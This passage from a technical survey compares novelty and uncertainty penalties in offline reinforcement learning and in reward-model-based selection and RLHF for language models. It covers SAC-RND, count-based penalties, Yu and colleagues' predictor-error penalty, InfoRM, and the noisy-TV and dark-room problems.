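A small example suggests why this helps. Nikulin and colleagues created four states, each with familiar actions in a different corner of a square, and plotted the direction in which the score fell fastest. With concatenation, the directions were noisy and pointed to the familiar corner only from nearby, whereas with FiLM they were smooth and pointed to the correct corner from everywhere in the square. Nikulin and colleagues caution that they can't draw general conclusions from this picture, although it fits the test without a critic.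 An alternative to FiLM, combining the inputs by multiplication in every layer of the target, worked about as well but required much more computation.

This requirement may help explain why, on locomotion data, Jeong and colleagues' penalty worked best with a smoother target than their exploration bonus did. It doesn't explain why very small bandwidths worked best in mazes.

### Results against ensembles

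Nikulin and colleagues' resulting agent, SAC-RND, uses a FiLM target and two value networks. Its main competitors, SAC-N, EDAC, RORL and MSG, estimate uncertainty from disagreement among many value networks. They also compared it with three methods that don't use large ensembles: CQL, TD3+BC, which pulls the policy towards recorded actions, and IQL, which avoids estimating the values of unseen actions.

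SAC-RND averaged 85.2 on 18 locomotion datasets, the same as EDAC and close to RORL's 85.7. However, RORL's average omits three datasets on which SAC-RND scored well. The table gives averages for six mazes and for the 15 locomotion datasets on which all the methods except MSG have scores.

| Method | Value networks | Locomotion | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-RND | 2 | 82.3 | 76.6 |
| SAC-N | Up to 500 | 82.5 | – |
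| EDAC | Up to 50 | 82.9 | – |
| RORL | Up to 20 | 85.7 | 65.2 |
| MSG | Ensemble | – | 83.6 |
| CQL | No large ensemble | 70.2 | 50.6 |
| IQL | No large ensemble | 68.9 | 63.0 |
| TD3+BC | No large ensemble | 67.5 | 27.3 |

SAC-RND matched SAC-N and EDAC on locomotion with far fewer value networks, but RORL scored over three points higher. In the mazes, SAC-RND did better than RORL and worse than MSG, while Nikulin and colleagues could not get SAC-N or EDAC to score above zero.

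SAC-RND saves more computing time when compared with larger ensembles. A million training updates took about 20 minutes with SAC-RND, 21 minutes with an ensemble of ten value networks, 30 minutes with twenty and seven hours with 500.

SAC-RND also needs careful tuning. The best penalty weight ranged from 0.1 on one dataset to 25 on another, and Nikulin and colleagues chose it separately for each dataset by testing up to 11 values. They report that satisfactory results require testing at least five trained policies in the real environment. Such testing may be impossible in the settings offline learning is meant for, such as medical treatment.

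The locomotion result held up better than the maze result. Yang and colleagues report ten-run averages for SAC-RND that are less than three points below the original four-run average on locomotion but almost 16 points below it in the mazes. In one medium-sized maze, the original runs had a standard deviation of 35.7, so four runs were too few for a reliable average.

### Count-based penalties

Counting would provide a penalty with a clearer meaning, but it has the same difficulty in telling actions apart. Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from a penalty of

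α√(log(1/δ)/n),

where n is the count of a state-action pair and δ is the permitted probability of error. Lowering δ from 0.5 to 0.05 roughly doubles the penalty. For Atari games, they first estimated n with an elliptical score built from the value network's last-layer features. The estimates could not reliably separate actions in the dataset from other actions in the same state.

Count estimates for states alone were more reliable, so Hong and colleagues used them to set the strength of a CQL penalty, making it stronger in rarely seen states. The penalty already lowers the values of actions the policy favours relative to recorded ones, so the count isn't needed to identify unfamiliar actions.

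Their agent also learns values for a range of δ and adjusts δ during play, based on how well each setting's predictions match what happens. The table shows its scores on 17 Atari games, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the original DQN gets 100.

| Training data | CQL | Count-based, fixed δ | Count-based, adjustable δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of DQN's experience | 56.9 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
| 5% of DQN's experience | 105.7 | 105.9 | 110.1 |
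| First 10% of DQN's experience | 65.8 | 64.7 | 77.8 |

With a fixed δ, the count-based agent did no better than plain CQL. The improvement, which is clear only on the third dataset, therefore seems to come from adjusting the pessimism during play rather than from the counts. An agent that must choose one level of caution in advance would not get this benefit.

Hong and colleagues also used the same count term with both signs in one agent. Subtracting it gives a lower estimate of each action's value, and adding it gives an upper one. After offline training, the agent explored by choosing the action with the highest upper estimate among those whose lower estimate was not too far below the best. In each of five games, it improved on its offline score and finished ahead of CQL. On Asterix, its score rose from 25.9 to 159.5, while CQL's rose from 18.6 to 52.7. CQL often improved least, probably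 because its pessimism also discouraged useful exploration.

Other researchers have tried to make the counts more precise. *Grid-Mapping Pseudo-Count Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides the inputs into a grid. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to turn each state-action pair into a sequence of labels and counts how often similar sequences occur. It then penalizes the value of the next action, as Rezaeifar and colleagues do.

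### Penalties inside a learned model

An offline agent can also train a model of the environment and practise in it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the field, describes two early methods, MOPO and MOReL, which penalize the agent for entering regions where the model is likely to be wrong. If the penalty is large enough to account for the model's error, the agent's estimated performance in the penalized model is a lower bound on its real performance.

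Subtracting the penalty from the reward works in this setting because the model produces state-action pairs that are not in the dataset, and the agent trains on them, so their large novelty scores enter the training targets. Counts can also provide the penalty, as in a 2023 model-based method by Kim and Oh, which Yang and colleagues cite.

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration*, penalize the next action's value and stop each simulated sequence before it strays too far from the data. Their Morse network gives every state-action pair a certainty M between 0 and 1, and the penalty is −log M. They train the network to give recorded actions high certainty and random actions low certainty. During a simulation they multiply the certainties of successive steps and stop when the product falls below a threshold, which is 0.95 for locomotion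 tasks. With that threshold, if every step has a certainty of 0.99, the simulation stops at the sixth step.

The stopping rule is necessary because the Morse network extrapolates poorly to states outside the dataset. The score meant to detect the model's errors can therefore become unreliable in the same states as the model. Letting simulations stray farther from the dataset lowered performance.

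On 12 locomotion datasets, the agent averaged 80.9 with simulated data and 73.1 without it. When Srinivasan and Knottenbelt removed the penalty from the value targets, the average with simulated data fell to 70.7, so simulated data improved the average only when the value penalty was in place. The policy still favoured actions with high certainty in that test, so the drop measures only the effect of also penalizing the values. Removing the value penalty helped on two of the three datasets of random behaviour, perhaps because random actions are harder for the network to separate from the recorded ones.

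### Comparison with ReBRAC

A novelty score is also worth the extra effort only if it improves on simpler ways of staying close to the data. One of the strongest is ReBRAC, which *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) developed from TD3+BC. According to *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025), TD3+BC penalizes departures from recorded actions only when training the policy, while ReBRAC can also penalize them in the value targets. ReBRAC also uses larger networks, larger training batches and layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale.

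These changes made a large difference without any novelty score. In the scores that Yang and colleagues compiled, TD3+BC averaged about 71 on locomotion and 27.3 in the mazes, while ReBRAC averaged 81.2 and 76.8. SAC-RND also uses layer normalization and penalizes both the policy and the value targets, so its large lead over TD3+BC is weak evidence that measuring novelty helped.

In the same table, SAC-RND scored 1.4 points higher than ReBRAC on locomotion and 16 points lower in the mazes. The distributional version was almost five points ahead of ReBRAC on locomotion and about level in the mazes, and the Fourier-feature target from 2026 gave a similar result. More than a quarter of the distributional version's locomotion lead came from a single dataset, in which a one-legged robot hopped at random and the scores were 32.7 for the distributional version and 8.1 for ReBRAC. Novelty probably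 has a real advantage here, because imitating the recorded actions works poorly when they are random, while a novelty penalty allows any action that the data cover.

ReBRAC has scored higher than the autoencoder agent with human demonstrations. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* reports a score of 103.5 for ReBRAC on the pen-turning task, compared with 59.2 for the autoencoder agent. The scores come from separate papers, which may have used different versions of the data.

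In 2025 and 2026, novelty penalties were competitive with ReBRAC but showed no consistent advantage on the standard benchmarks. The best variants lead on locomotion by a few points, usually after separate tuning for each dataset. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt's model-based agent used one setting for all locomotion tasks and averaged 80.9 on 12 datasets. ReBRAC averaged 71.0 on the same datasets in Yang and colleagues' table, but the model-based agent also trained on simulated data.

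## Novelty penalties on learned reward models

A reward model for language is in some ways easier to protect than an offline agent's value network. Each prompt gets only one response, so the calculation includes no estimates of later actions that could be inflated, and the penalty can be subtracted directly from the reward. Best-of-N is even simpler because the novelty score doesn't need a useful gradient.

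### A predictor that imitates the reward model

Yu and colleagues designed their penalty, caution, for this setting. As in random network distillation, the novelty score is the error of a predictor that imitates a fixed target. Here, however, the target is part of the reward model: the list of numbers that its first ten layers compute from a prompt and response. If P is the predictor's output and T the target's, the system returns the response with the highest value of

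r − λ‖P − T‖²,

where r is the reward model's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the penalty costs about as much as computing the reward.

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on at most 5,000 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to training problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. These answers needed no labels. They stand in for the training data of the reward model, OASST (named after the OpenAssistant project), which was trained on different data. The penalty therefore measures how unusual a response is for Llama, which may differ from how far it is from anything annotators judged. A kind of answer that annotators often rated but Llama rarely writes would receive a large penalty, although the reward model may score it accurately.

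Llama generated up to 512 responses to each test problem, and a response counted as good only if its answer was correct. The tests covered GSM8K and two sets the predictor had not trained on: MATH-500, which contains harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard, which contains reasoning tasks from outside mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N for each rule and at N = 512.

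| Selection rule | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at 512 samples by 9.6 percentage points and the best accuracy across all sample counts (N) by 3.3 points. The paper reports a 15.5% gain, but that is a relative figure comparing the combined rule at its best N with the reward model at 512. It also says accuracy rises steadily with N, but the combined rule's accuracy at 512 is 1.5 points below its best. Accuracy at 512 matters more in practice than the best accuracy, because finding the best N requires problems with known answers.

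The effect on MATH-500 was small, and the confidence intervals for the two best scores overlap. On BigBench-Hard, the response the reward model scored highest out of 512 was almost always wrong. The penalty prevented much of this drop in accuracy, but the combined rule still scored 7.5 points lower at N = 512 than at its best N.

### Why the penalty alone often wins

On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the penalty alone worked better than the penalty combined with the reward model's score. On GSM8K, the penalty alone came within 1.3 points of the combined rule. This is surprising, because the penalty contains no information about whether an answer is correct. Used alone, it selects the response that most resembles Llama's usual answers to GSM8K problems.

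One possible reason is that typical answers are more often right. If a model usually solves a problem, its correct solutions resemble one another, while its mistakes vary. Choosing a typical solution then works somewhat like taking a majority vote. This can't fully explain the result on BigBench-Hard, where Llama usually failed, so its typical answer would often be wrong.

Format probably explains part of the gain. The GSM8K prompt requires a last line with four hash signs and the numerical answer. In one example from Yu and colleagues, a long response to a laundry problem calculates 50 pounds instead of 100 and omits the required last line. It ranked first out of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty. In another example, a short, correct and properly formatted solution to a problem about hamsters and guinea pigs rose from 976th to first.

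The paper prints six responses to illustrate the method, and only the three correct ones have the required last line, so these examples can't separate correctness from format. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer but some ignore the format, and that the penalty alone at least filters those out. If the grading program reads an answer only from the required line, some of the improvement comes from choosing answers that the program can read.

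A simple control would be to discard the badly formatted responses first and then apply best-of-N with the reward model. If accuracy still fell at large N and the penalty still prevented the fall, the penalty would be detecting something other than bad formatting. Yu and colleagues do not report such a test.

Response length may matter too. The experiments cut off responses at 500 tokens (words or parts of words) on GSM8K and 1,024 on the other benchmarks, so a long response may end before stating an answer. The reward model tended to give higher scores to elaborate responses, so drawing more samples created more chances of selecting one that had been cut off.

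The success of the penalty alone also shows that the reward model's score contained little useful information at large N. On BigBench-Hard, adding the score to the penalty-only rule halved accuracy, from 22.1% to 11.0%. A penalty with a fixed weight can't correct this, because it lowers the rank of unusual responses but doesn't reduce the reward's influence among typical ones. If the reward model also ranks those badly, the only remedy within this method is to increase λ until the reward has almost no influence.

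The best setting on GSM8K was already close to that. Yu and colleagues rescaled each score to mean 0 and variance 1 before combining the two. In their tests of different weights, 0 means the reward alone and 1 means the penalty alone, so they apparently took a weighted average instead of using the formula above directly. The appendix gives the weight for the main results as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but only 0.8 fits the scores. At that weight, the penalty counts four times as much as the reward.

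All three benchmarks have one correct answer per problem, so preferring typical text does little harm. If the request were for a poem or a research idea, typicality would be a poorer guide to quality.

### What the predictor should imitate

The choice of target made a large difference. Yu and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with a randomly initialized target, as in standard RND, and got these accuracies at 512 samples:

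| Weight on the penalty | Reward-model target | Random target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| 0.4 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.8 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| 1 | 79.8 | 72.9 |

With a weight of 0.8, the random target still added 3.7 points at 512 samples, but it lowered the accuracy at the best N from 78.9% to 78.1%. The reward-model target raised accuracy in both cases. This is probably because a random network responds to many differences between texts that are unrelated to quality. Human preferences have shaped the reward model's features, so an unusual value in them is more likely to affect the reward.

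Yu and colleagues think their results support researchers such as Nikulin and colleagues, who found that prediction error can work as a penalty. The results support this general idea more than they support RND itself, because Yu and colleagues' own version of RND worked poorly.

Yu and colleagues also found that a predictor can imitate its target too well. Predictors with the reward model's own architecture had an average error of 0.127, about half that of the simplified predictors (0.242 to 0.281). But final accuracy was lower with the full architecture, at 78.4% and 80.2%, than with the simplified one, at 81.3% to 82.2%. The researchers suggest that the stronger predictors also imitated the target on unfamiliar responses, which would make the penalty too small there. Burda and colleagues considered this failure unlikely with ordinary training.

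The pattern holds only between the two architectures. Among the simplified predictors, the one with the lowest error had the highest final accuracy. The experiment also measures detection indirectly, through the accuracy of the chosen answers.

Imitating deeper layers seemed to help. Accuracy at the largest N was 77% with two layers and 84% with ten. This test used only 100 problems, so differences of two or three points between neighbouring settings mean little.

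### A guarantee for a linear case

Yu and colleagues prove that the penalty helps in a simplified model where each response is a list of normally distributed features. The true reward is a weighted sum of some of these features. The learned reward weights those features correctly but also gives weight to others that should not count.

The predictor trains on data in which the irrelevant features are always zero, so training never changes its weights for those features. Its error on a new response therefore measures how far these features are from zero. Subtracting enough of this error cancels any reward a response could gain from them.

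Let ρ be the standard deviation of the learned reward's error divided by that of the true reward. Ordinary best-of-N then obtains, on average, a fraction

1 / √(1 + ρ²)

of the true reward of the best available response. If ρ is 1, this is 71%, however many samples it draws. With the penalty, the average shortfall stays below a constant. The best available reward keeps growing, roughly as √(2 log N), so the fraction obtained approaches 100%.

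This does not explain the decline on GSM8K. In the linear model, as with the independent normal noise that Gao and colleagues considered, ordinary best-of-N still improves with more samples, but more slowly than it could. The theorem shows that a penalty can recover this kind of loss, but it does not cover the case where more samples make results worse.

The guarantee may also need very many samples. Suppose ρ is 1, the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, and a single irrelevant feature has variance 1 and weight 1. The guaranteed result then overtakes best-of-N at about 200 samples. With 100 such features and the same total error in the reward, overtaking it would take more than 10²⁵⁰ samples. The penalty might help with far fewer samples, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

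Finally, the proof concerns a different score from the one that worked best in the experiments. The score in the proof uses randomly initialized targets, which did poorly, and subtracts the length of the prediction error instead of its square.

### Penalizing responses or limiting their probabilities

Caution applies pessimism to individual responses by lowering their rewards. Huang and colleagues' alternative to best-of-N instead applies it to the distribution, by limiting how far a response's probability can rise above its starting level.

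Yu and colleagues criticize the distribution-level method as too conservative. It treats all unlikely responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them, so it can reject a better answer just because the starting model rarely writes similar ones. They also say the method struggles to beat best-of-N when N is well chosen. Adam Block is an author of both papers, so the criticism doesn't come from a rival group.

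Suppose a prompt has an excellent response and an exploit, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a distribution-level rule allows no probability to rise more than a hundredfold. Neither response can appear more than 1% of the time. Selection with a novelty penalty could pick the excellent response whenever it is sampled, provided its features look familiar. But if the exploit's features also look familiar, the penalty does not protect against it, while the distribution-level rule still limits it to 1%.

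Huang and colleagues' guarantee requires only that the reward model's average error be small, wherever the errors lie. Caution protects against errors only when they fall on responses with a high novelty score, but it can gain more in that case.

On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues compared the methods and two other variants of best-of-N that soften the selection or randomize the number of samples. They report that performance declined less at large N with caution than with these alternatives. Adding the penalty to each alternative gave results about as stable as the penalty alone. The comparison used only this benchmark, where the question about format also applies.

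### One formula with two signs

A penalty still needs a size, and the choice of λ so far has been a matter of trial and error. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a size from the KL penalty that developers already use. It replaces the single reward r with a probability distribution over the rewards that a response might deserve. It then condenses that distribution into one number:

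±β log E[exp(±r/β)].

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty, E denotes the average over the distribution, and the signs are either both plus or both minus. With plus signs, the exponential gives the highest plausible rewards the most weight, so uncertainty raises the result. This version follows from treating exp(r/β) as proportional to the probability that a response is good and averaging over the uncertainty about r. With minus signs, the lowest rewards get the most weight, and the result is what an adversary would reach by changing the distribution to minimize the average reward plus β times the KL divergence from the original.

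For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula reduces to

μ ± σ²/(2β).

If the mean is 1, the variance is 0.4 and β is 0.2, the adjustment is 0.4/(2 × 0.2) = 1, so the result is 2 with plus signs and 0 with minus signs. The bonus and the penalty are the same size because the normal distribution is symmetric.

The bonus and the penalty can differ greatly when the distribution of rewards is lopsided. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a reward of 1 and two give it −1. The mean is 0.6. With β = 0.1, the optimistic result is about 0.98 and the pessimistic one about −0.84, so the bonus is 0.38 and the penalty 1.44. Reversing the sign of the bonus would give a penalty about a quarter the size of the one the formula gives.

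The shortcut for normal distributions fails in the same example. The variance is 0.64, so μ − σ²/(2β) equals −2.6, far below the lowest reward any of the ten models gave.

The pessimistic formula also includes three rules that Coste and colleagues proposed for ensembles of reward models. When β is very large, it gives the ensemble's average reward, and as β approaches zero, it gives the lowest. In between, the normal approximation gives the average minus a multiple of the variance. Coste and colleagues left that multiple to be tuned, whereas the formula sets it to 1/(2β). A weak KL penalty (small β) therefore comes with a strong uncertainty penalty, which is sensible because the policy is then freer to exploit errors in the reward model. However, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* notes that the two strengths need not be linked.

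This penalty grows with the variance of an estimate, while the error margins in the guarantees grow with its standard deviation. So for an average of n rewards, the penalty shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. Yu and colleagues' squared prediction error is also closer to a variance than to a standard deviation.

The difference can change which option wins. In the earlier example, A averaged 0.60 with a standard error of 0.05, and B averaged 0.65 with a standard error of 0.25, so their variances are 0.0025 and 0.0625. With β = 0.2, subtracting σ²/(2β) gives about 0.59 for A and 0.49 for B, so A wins. With β = 1, it gives about 0.60 for A and 0.62 for B, so B wins. The two options tie at β = 0.6.

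A variance penalty measures how much an adversary with a limited KL budget could lower the expected reward. This is a different quantity from an error margin, and it doesn't carry an error margin's guarantee that the true reward is unlikely to lie below the penalized one. When σ is less than 2β, the penalty is smaller than one standard deviation.

The formula also depends on a good estimate of the variance. With five reward models, that estimate is typically off by about 71%, even if the rewards are normally distributed. Standard preference training adds to the problem because it gives a near tie and a clear win the same label. The paper's argument is theoretical, and its main text does not test the prescribed penalty experimentally.

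### Penalties during RLHF training

The evidence for penalties adapted from exploration bonuses comes mostly from best-of-N sampling. Full RLHF is a harder test because training can reinforce any exploit the penalty misses. Most early work on penalties in full RLHF measured uncertainty by the disagreement among several reward models. These ensembles reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it, partly because their members can share mistakes. They also require keeping several large networks in memory.

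In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) used an elliptical score to avoid that overhead. They built the score's matrix, M, from the features that enter the reward model's last layer, using every response in the preference data. The uncertainty of a new response is its elliptical score times b, a constant that depends on the data and the required confidence. In a synthetic test with known true rewards, the score tracked the gap between the learned reward and the true one.

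A comparison shows only which of two responses is better, so it carries information about the features in which they differ. If annotators always compare two long answers, the data contain little information about how much length should count, but M would still record many observations of long answers and rate length as familiar. The score could then be too low for a policy that gains reward by making short answers longer.

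Zhang and colleagues' method, AdvPO, looks for the single set of last-layer weights that is worst for the policy as a whole, among those the data make plausible. This replaces subtracting the uncertainty from each response's reward. AdvPO also compares the policy with reference responses that are known to be acceptable. If g is the difference between the policy's average features and those of the reference responses, the total penalty is b√(gᵀM⁻¹g), the elliptical score of g.

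For example, let M = diag(100, 1) and b = 1. Three quarters of the policy's responses have the features (1, 1), the rest have (1, −1), and the reference responses average (1, 0). Each of the policy's responses has an elliptical score of about 1, so an ordinary penalty would subtract about 1 from every reward. The policy's average features minus the reference average is g = (0, 0.5), which has a score of 0.5. The worst plausible weights lower the reward of (1, 1) by 1 but raise the reward of (1, −1) by 1.

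Two equally unfamiliar responses therefore receive adjustments of opposite sign. This is reasonable if the reward is linear, because an error in the second weight that inflates one response's reward must deflate the other's. Penalizing each response separately would treat both rewards as inflated, which can't happen at once. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method is less pessimistic than penalties on individual responses. They report that it improved RLHF on one dialogue dataset and one for summarization, in evaluations that included human judges.

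*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a penalty that compares the reward distribution of each new response with those of recently sampled ones, so its reference data come from the policy's recent output instead of a fixed dataset. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) multiplies a response's advantage (its reward relative to other responses to the same prompt) by the signal variance divided by the sum of the signal and noise variances, instead of subtracting a penalty. If the signal variance is 1 and the noise variance is 3, an advantage of 2 becomes 0.5 and one of −2 becomes −0.5. An uncertain response then has less influence on training in either direction, whereas a penalty would discourage it.

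A more direct test of a distance penalty comes from Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short list of numbers and learns to keep only what helps to predict human preferences. They then sample responses from the language model as it was before reinforcement learning, and compute the mean m and covariance matrix Σ of those numbers. During training, they subtract a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance,

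√((s − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − m)),

where s is the compressed form of the new response.

The Mahalanobis distance resembles the elliptical score, but it measures distance from the average response and doesn't depend on the amount of data. If the reference data doubled without changing their spread, the elliptical score would fall by about 30%, while the distance would stay the same. The distance can therefore identify an unusual response, but it doesn't measure how precisely the reward model has learned the rewards of common ones. Miao and colleagues call the method distribution-level because it measures distance from a distribution, although it penalizes each response separately.

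They trained four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with PPO and asked GPT-4 to compare the responses. The table gives results for three of them. Each number is the percentage of comparisons that the model with the distance penalty won, minus the percentage it lost. All the models in the table used InfoRM, so the comparisons isolate the effect of the penalty.

| Language model | Opponent | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless | AlpacaFarm | PKU-SafeRLHF |
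|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | No penalty | 4.0 | 22.9 | 1.0 | 23.2 |
| Mistral-7B | No penalty | 12.1 | 21.7 | 7.2 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No penalty | 3.4 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 18.2 |
| Llama2-7B | KL penalty | 44.0 | 5.8 | 22.0 | 4.2 |
| Mistral-7B | KL penalty | 34.8 | 6.1 | 27.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KL penalty | 34.2 | 4.1 | 21.9 | 12.3 |

The distance penalty outperformed no penalty by the most on the two datasets about harmful requests, Anthropic-Harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF, and outperformed a KL penalty by the most on the other two, which test general helpfulness. This suggests that the KL penalty gave similar protection on harmful requests but made the models less helpful elsewhere. The size of the advantage over the KL penalty depends on how well the researchers tuned the KL penalty, and GPT-4's preferences are only a substitute for human ones.

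The choice of reward model mattered more than the penalty. On Anthropic-Helpful, replacing a standard reward model with InfoRM gave Llama2-7B a lead of 44.6 points. Adding the distance penalty gave a lead of 4.0 points over InfoRM alone.

The penalty may also depend on InfoRM. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify responses that exploited the reward model, and these lay far from the reference responses in InfoRM's compressed features. The same pattern did not appear in the features of a standard reward model. Yu and colleagues got useful scores from a standard reward model, but their score was a predictor's error rather than a distance, and they tested it only with best-of-N. Whether it would remain useful during full RLHF training on a standard reward model is an open question.

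## The noisy-TV problem when novelty is penalised

A novelty penalty treats a high novelty score as a sign that a learned reward may be wrong, but randomness can also produce a high score. Exploration researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. An agent that earns a bonus for prediction error may stay in front of a television showing random noise, because the next picture remains unpredictable however long the agent watches.

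Suppose each picture is a single number, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 every time. The error in a new corridor might start at 1 and fall to 0.01 after a few visits. From then on, the bonus for watching the screen is 25 times the bonus for visiting the corridor.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* by putting a television in a simulated maze with nine rooms and a single reward in the room farthest from the start. The bonus was the error in predicting features of the next observation from the current observation and the agent's action. Some agents used features from a fixed random network, and others used inverse-dynamics features, which come from a network trained to predict actions, as in E3B.

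The agent did not find the goal in any trial without a bonus, but usually learned to reach it every time with one. Burda and colleagues then added a television and an action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically with both kinds of features, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in long runs. The researchers also point out that a weak or poorly informed predictor causes the same problem even without randomness.

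### Random, triggered and endless noise

Noise can enter in several ways, and a score that works for one may fail on another. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) compared these types of noise in a small maze where the agent had to pass four obstacles.

In one version of the maze, the obstacles moved at random. BYOL-Explore, a strong method that rewards errors in predicting what happens next, rarely got the agent past the first two. With RND, the agent still explored the whole maze, because RND doesn't have to predict a random next observation.

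In another version, random pixels covered the agent's view whenever it did nothing. The BYOL-Explore agent endlessly chose to do nothing, and the RND agent also explored far less. Noise that the agent can trigger is a particular problem for inverse-dynamics features. They normally leave out whatever is unrelated to the agent's actions, but the noise from a television with a remote control is related to those actions.

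RND fails here, although its target is deterministic, because the noise keeps producing images that almost never repeat. Even 100 black or white pixels can form about 10³⁰ images. A table of counts would give nearly every one of them the full bonus, and RND's error falls only if the predictor learns to imitate the target on noise in general. When Jarrett and colleagues added random pixels to a quarter of all frames, regardless of what the agent did, RND again explored less. The score correctly measures the images' novelty, but that novelty has no value.

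### What the minus sign changes

Suppose a predictor has seen n outcomes of a random event with variance σ² and predicts their average. Its expected squared error on the next outcome is

σ² + σ²/n.

The first term is due to noise, and the second to limited data. For the screen of zeros and ones, σ² is 0.25, so the error is 0.5 after one observation and 0.2525 after a hundred, and it never falls below 0.25.

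When this error is used as a bonus, it keeps attracting the agent. Using it as a penalty keeps the policy away from static, which is desirable, but also from harmless variety. Suppose one option is worth 1.0 and has this random outcome, while another is worth 0.7 and is fully predictable. With a penalty weight of 2 and a hundred observations, the first option's value falls to 0.495, so the learner picks the second and loses 0.3 every time. A million observations would raise the first option's value only to 0.50. Subtracting only the ignorance term would leave it at 0.995 after a hundred observations.

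Avoiding randomness is reasonable when randomness is dangerous, as it is for a robot near a cliff. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) describes a penalty on surprise as a way to build in the belief that unpredictable places are worth less. In safe environments this belief is wrong, and the agent ends up facing a wall instead of exploring.

MOPO, the model-based offline method, penalises both noise in the environment and the model's ignorance, without separating them. Each model in its ensemble predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, and the penalty is the largest predicted standard deviation. A model that has learned a coin flip perfectly still predicts a large standard deviation, so the agent is penalised even though there is no model error to avoid. Good scores on D4RL's simulated robots are weak evidence against this fault, because those simulators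 are deterministic once the agent has chosen its action. A better test would add random but harmless transitions to an offline dataset, then check whether the agent still avoids them as the dataset grows.

### The dark room

If unpredictability is penalised, an agent can minimise the penalty by staying in the most predictable place it can find. Neuroscientists and philosophers have long debated a version of this problem. According to the free-energy principle, living things act and learn to minimise surprise, which is how improbable their sensations are under their own model of the world. Critics object that, if this were true, animals would find a dark, unchanging room and stay there.

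Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this objection as a dialogue in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Friston answers that surprise depends on the model as well as the sensations. An animal that expects a rich, changing environment would find a dark room surprising and leave, while some cave animals do live in the dark. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* gives a similar answer and includes the creature's preferences in the model. Thornton objects that if the model can contain anything, the principle is compatible with almost any behaviour.

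For a novelty penalty, the reference data take the place of the animal's model, so Friston's answer applies only if the data contain few dull responses, which will then look unfamiliar. If the data were full of brief refusals, refusing would look familiar and incur little penalty, like staying in the dark room in the original problem.

Minimizing surprise can produce useful behaviour when the environment itself is disruptive. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) gives the agent a reward of log p(s), where p is a density model fitted to the states seen so far in the episode. In Tetris, pieces keep arriving and pile up unless the agent clears rows, so keeping the board predictable requires playing well. The agents also learned to avoid fireballs in the game Doom and to keep a simulated humanoid from falling, all without a task reward. In a haunted-house maze, the agent had to accept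 some surprise early to reach a room that its pursuers could not enter.

Berseth and colleagues note that in static environments, where little happens unless the agent acts, a reward for minimizing surprise may have a trivial solution. They propose comparing how varied the visited states are under a random policy and under one trained to minimize surprise. If the variety is about the same, the environment is stable and minimizing surprise teaches little. Answering a single prompt is closer to this static case, because no new text appears unless the model writes it.

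An agent in *SMiRL* can also make a new place familiar by staying there, as a robot might do after building a shelter. A policy penalised for novelty relative to fixed reference data cannot make an unfamiliar response more familiar by repeating it.

Scores based on probability have a further problem, even with perfect reference data. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the data consist of sequences of 100 flips. Almost every sequence mixes heads and tails, but the single most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 100 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 70 heads. A penalty equal to −log p would therefore rate 100 heads as the most familiar sequence, although it would almost certainly never appear in the data. Penalizing responses that are unusually predictable, as well as those that are unusually surprising, would avoid this.

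Distance scores have a similar weakness, since they can make a response look more familiar than any real example. With 100 independent features, a reference response is typically at a Mahalanobis distance of about 10 from the average, but a response exactly at the average has a distance of 0. The elliptical score is also 0 for a response whose features are all zero.

### Predictions for language models

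A novelty score for a reward model usually takes the finished response as its input, so it has no random next state to predict. Noise still enters through the text itself, because names, numbers and phrases keep appearing in new combinations. If the score responds to those details and the reward doesn't, the penalty produces false alarms that more data may reduce only slowly.

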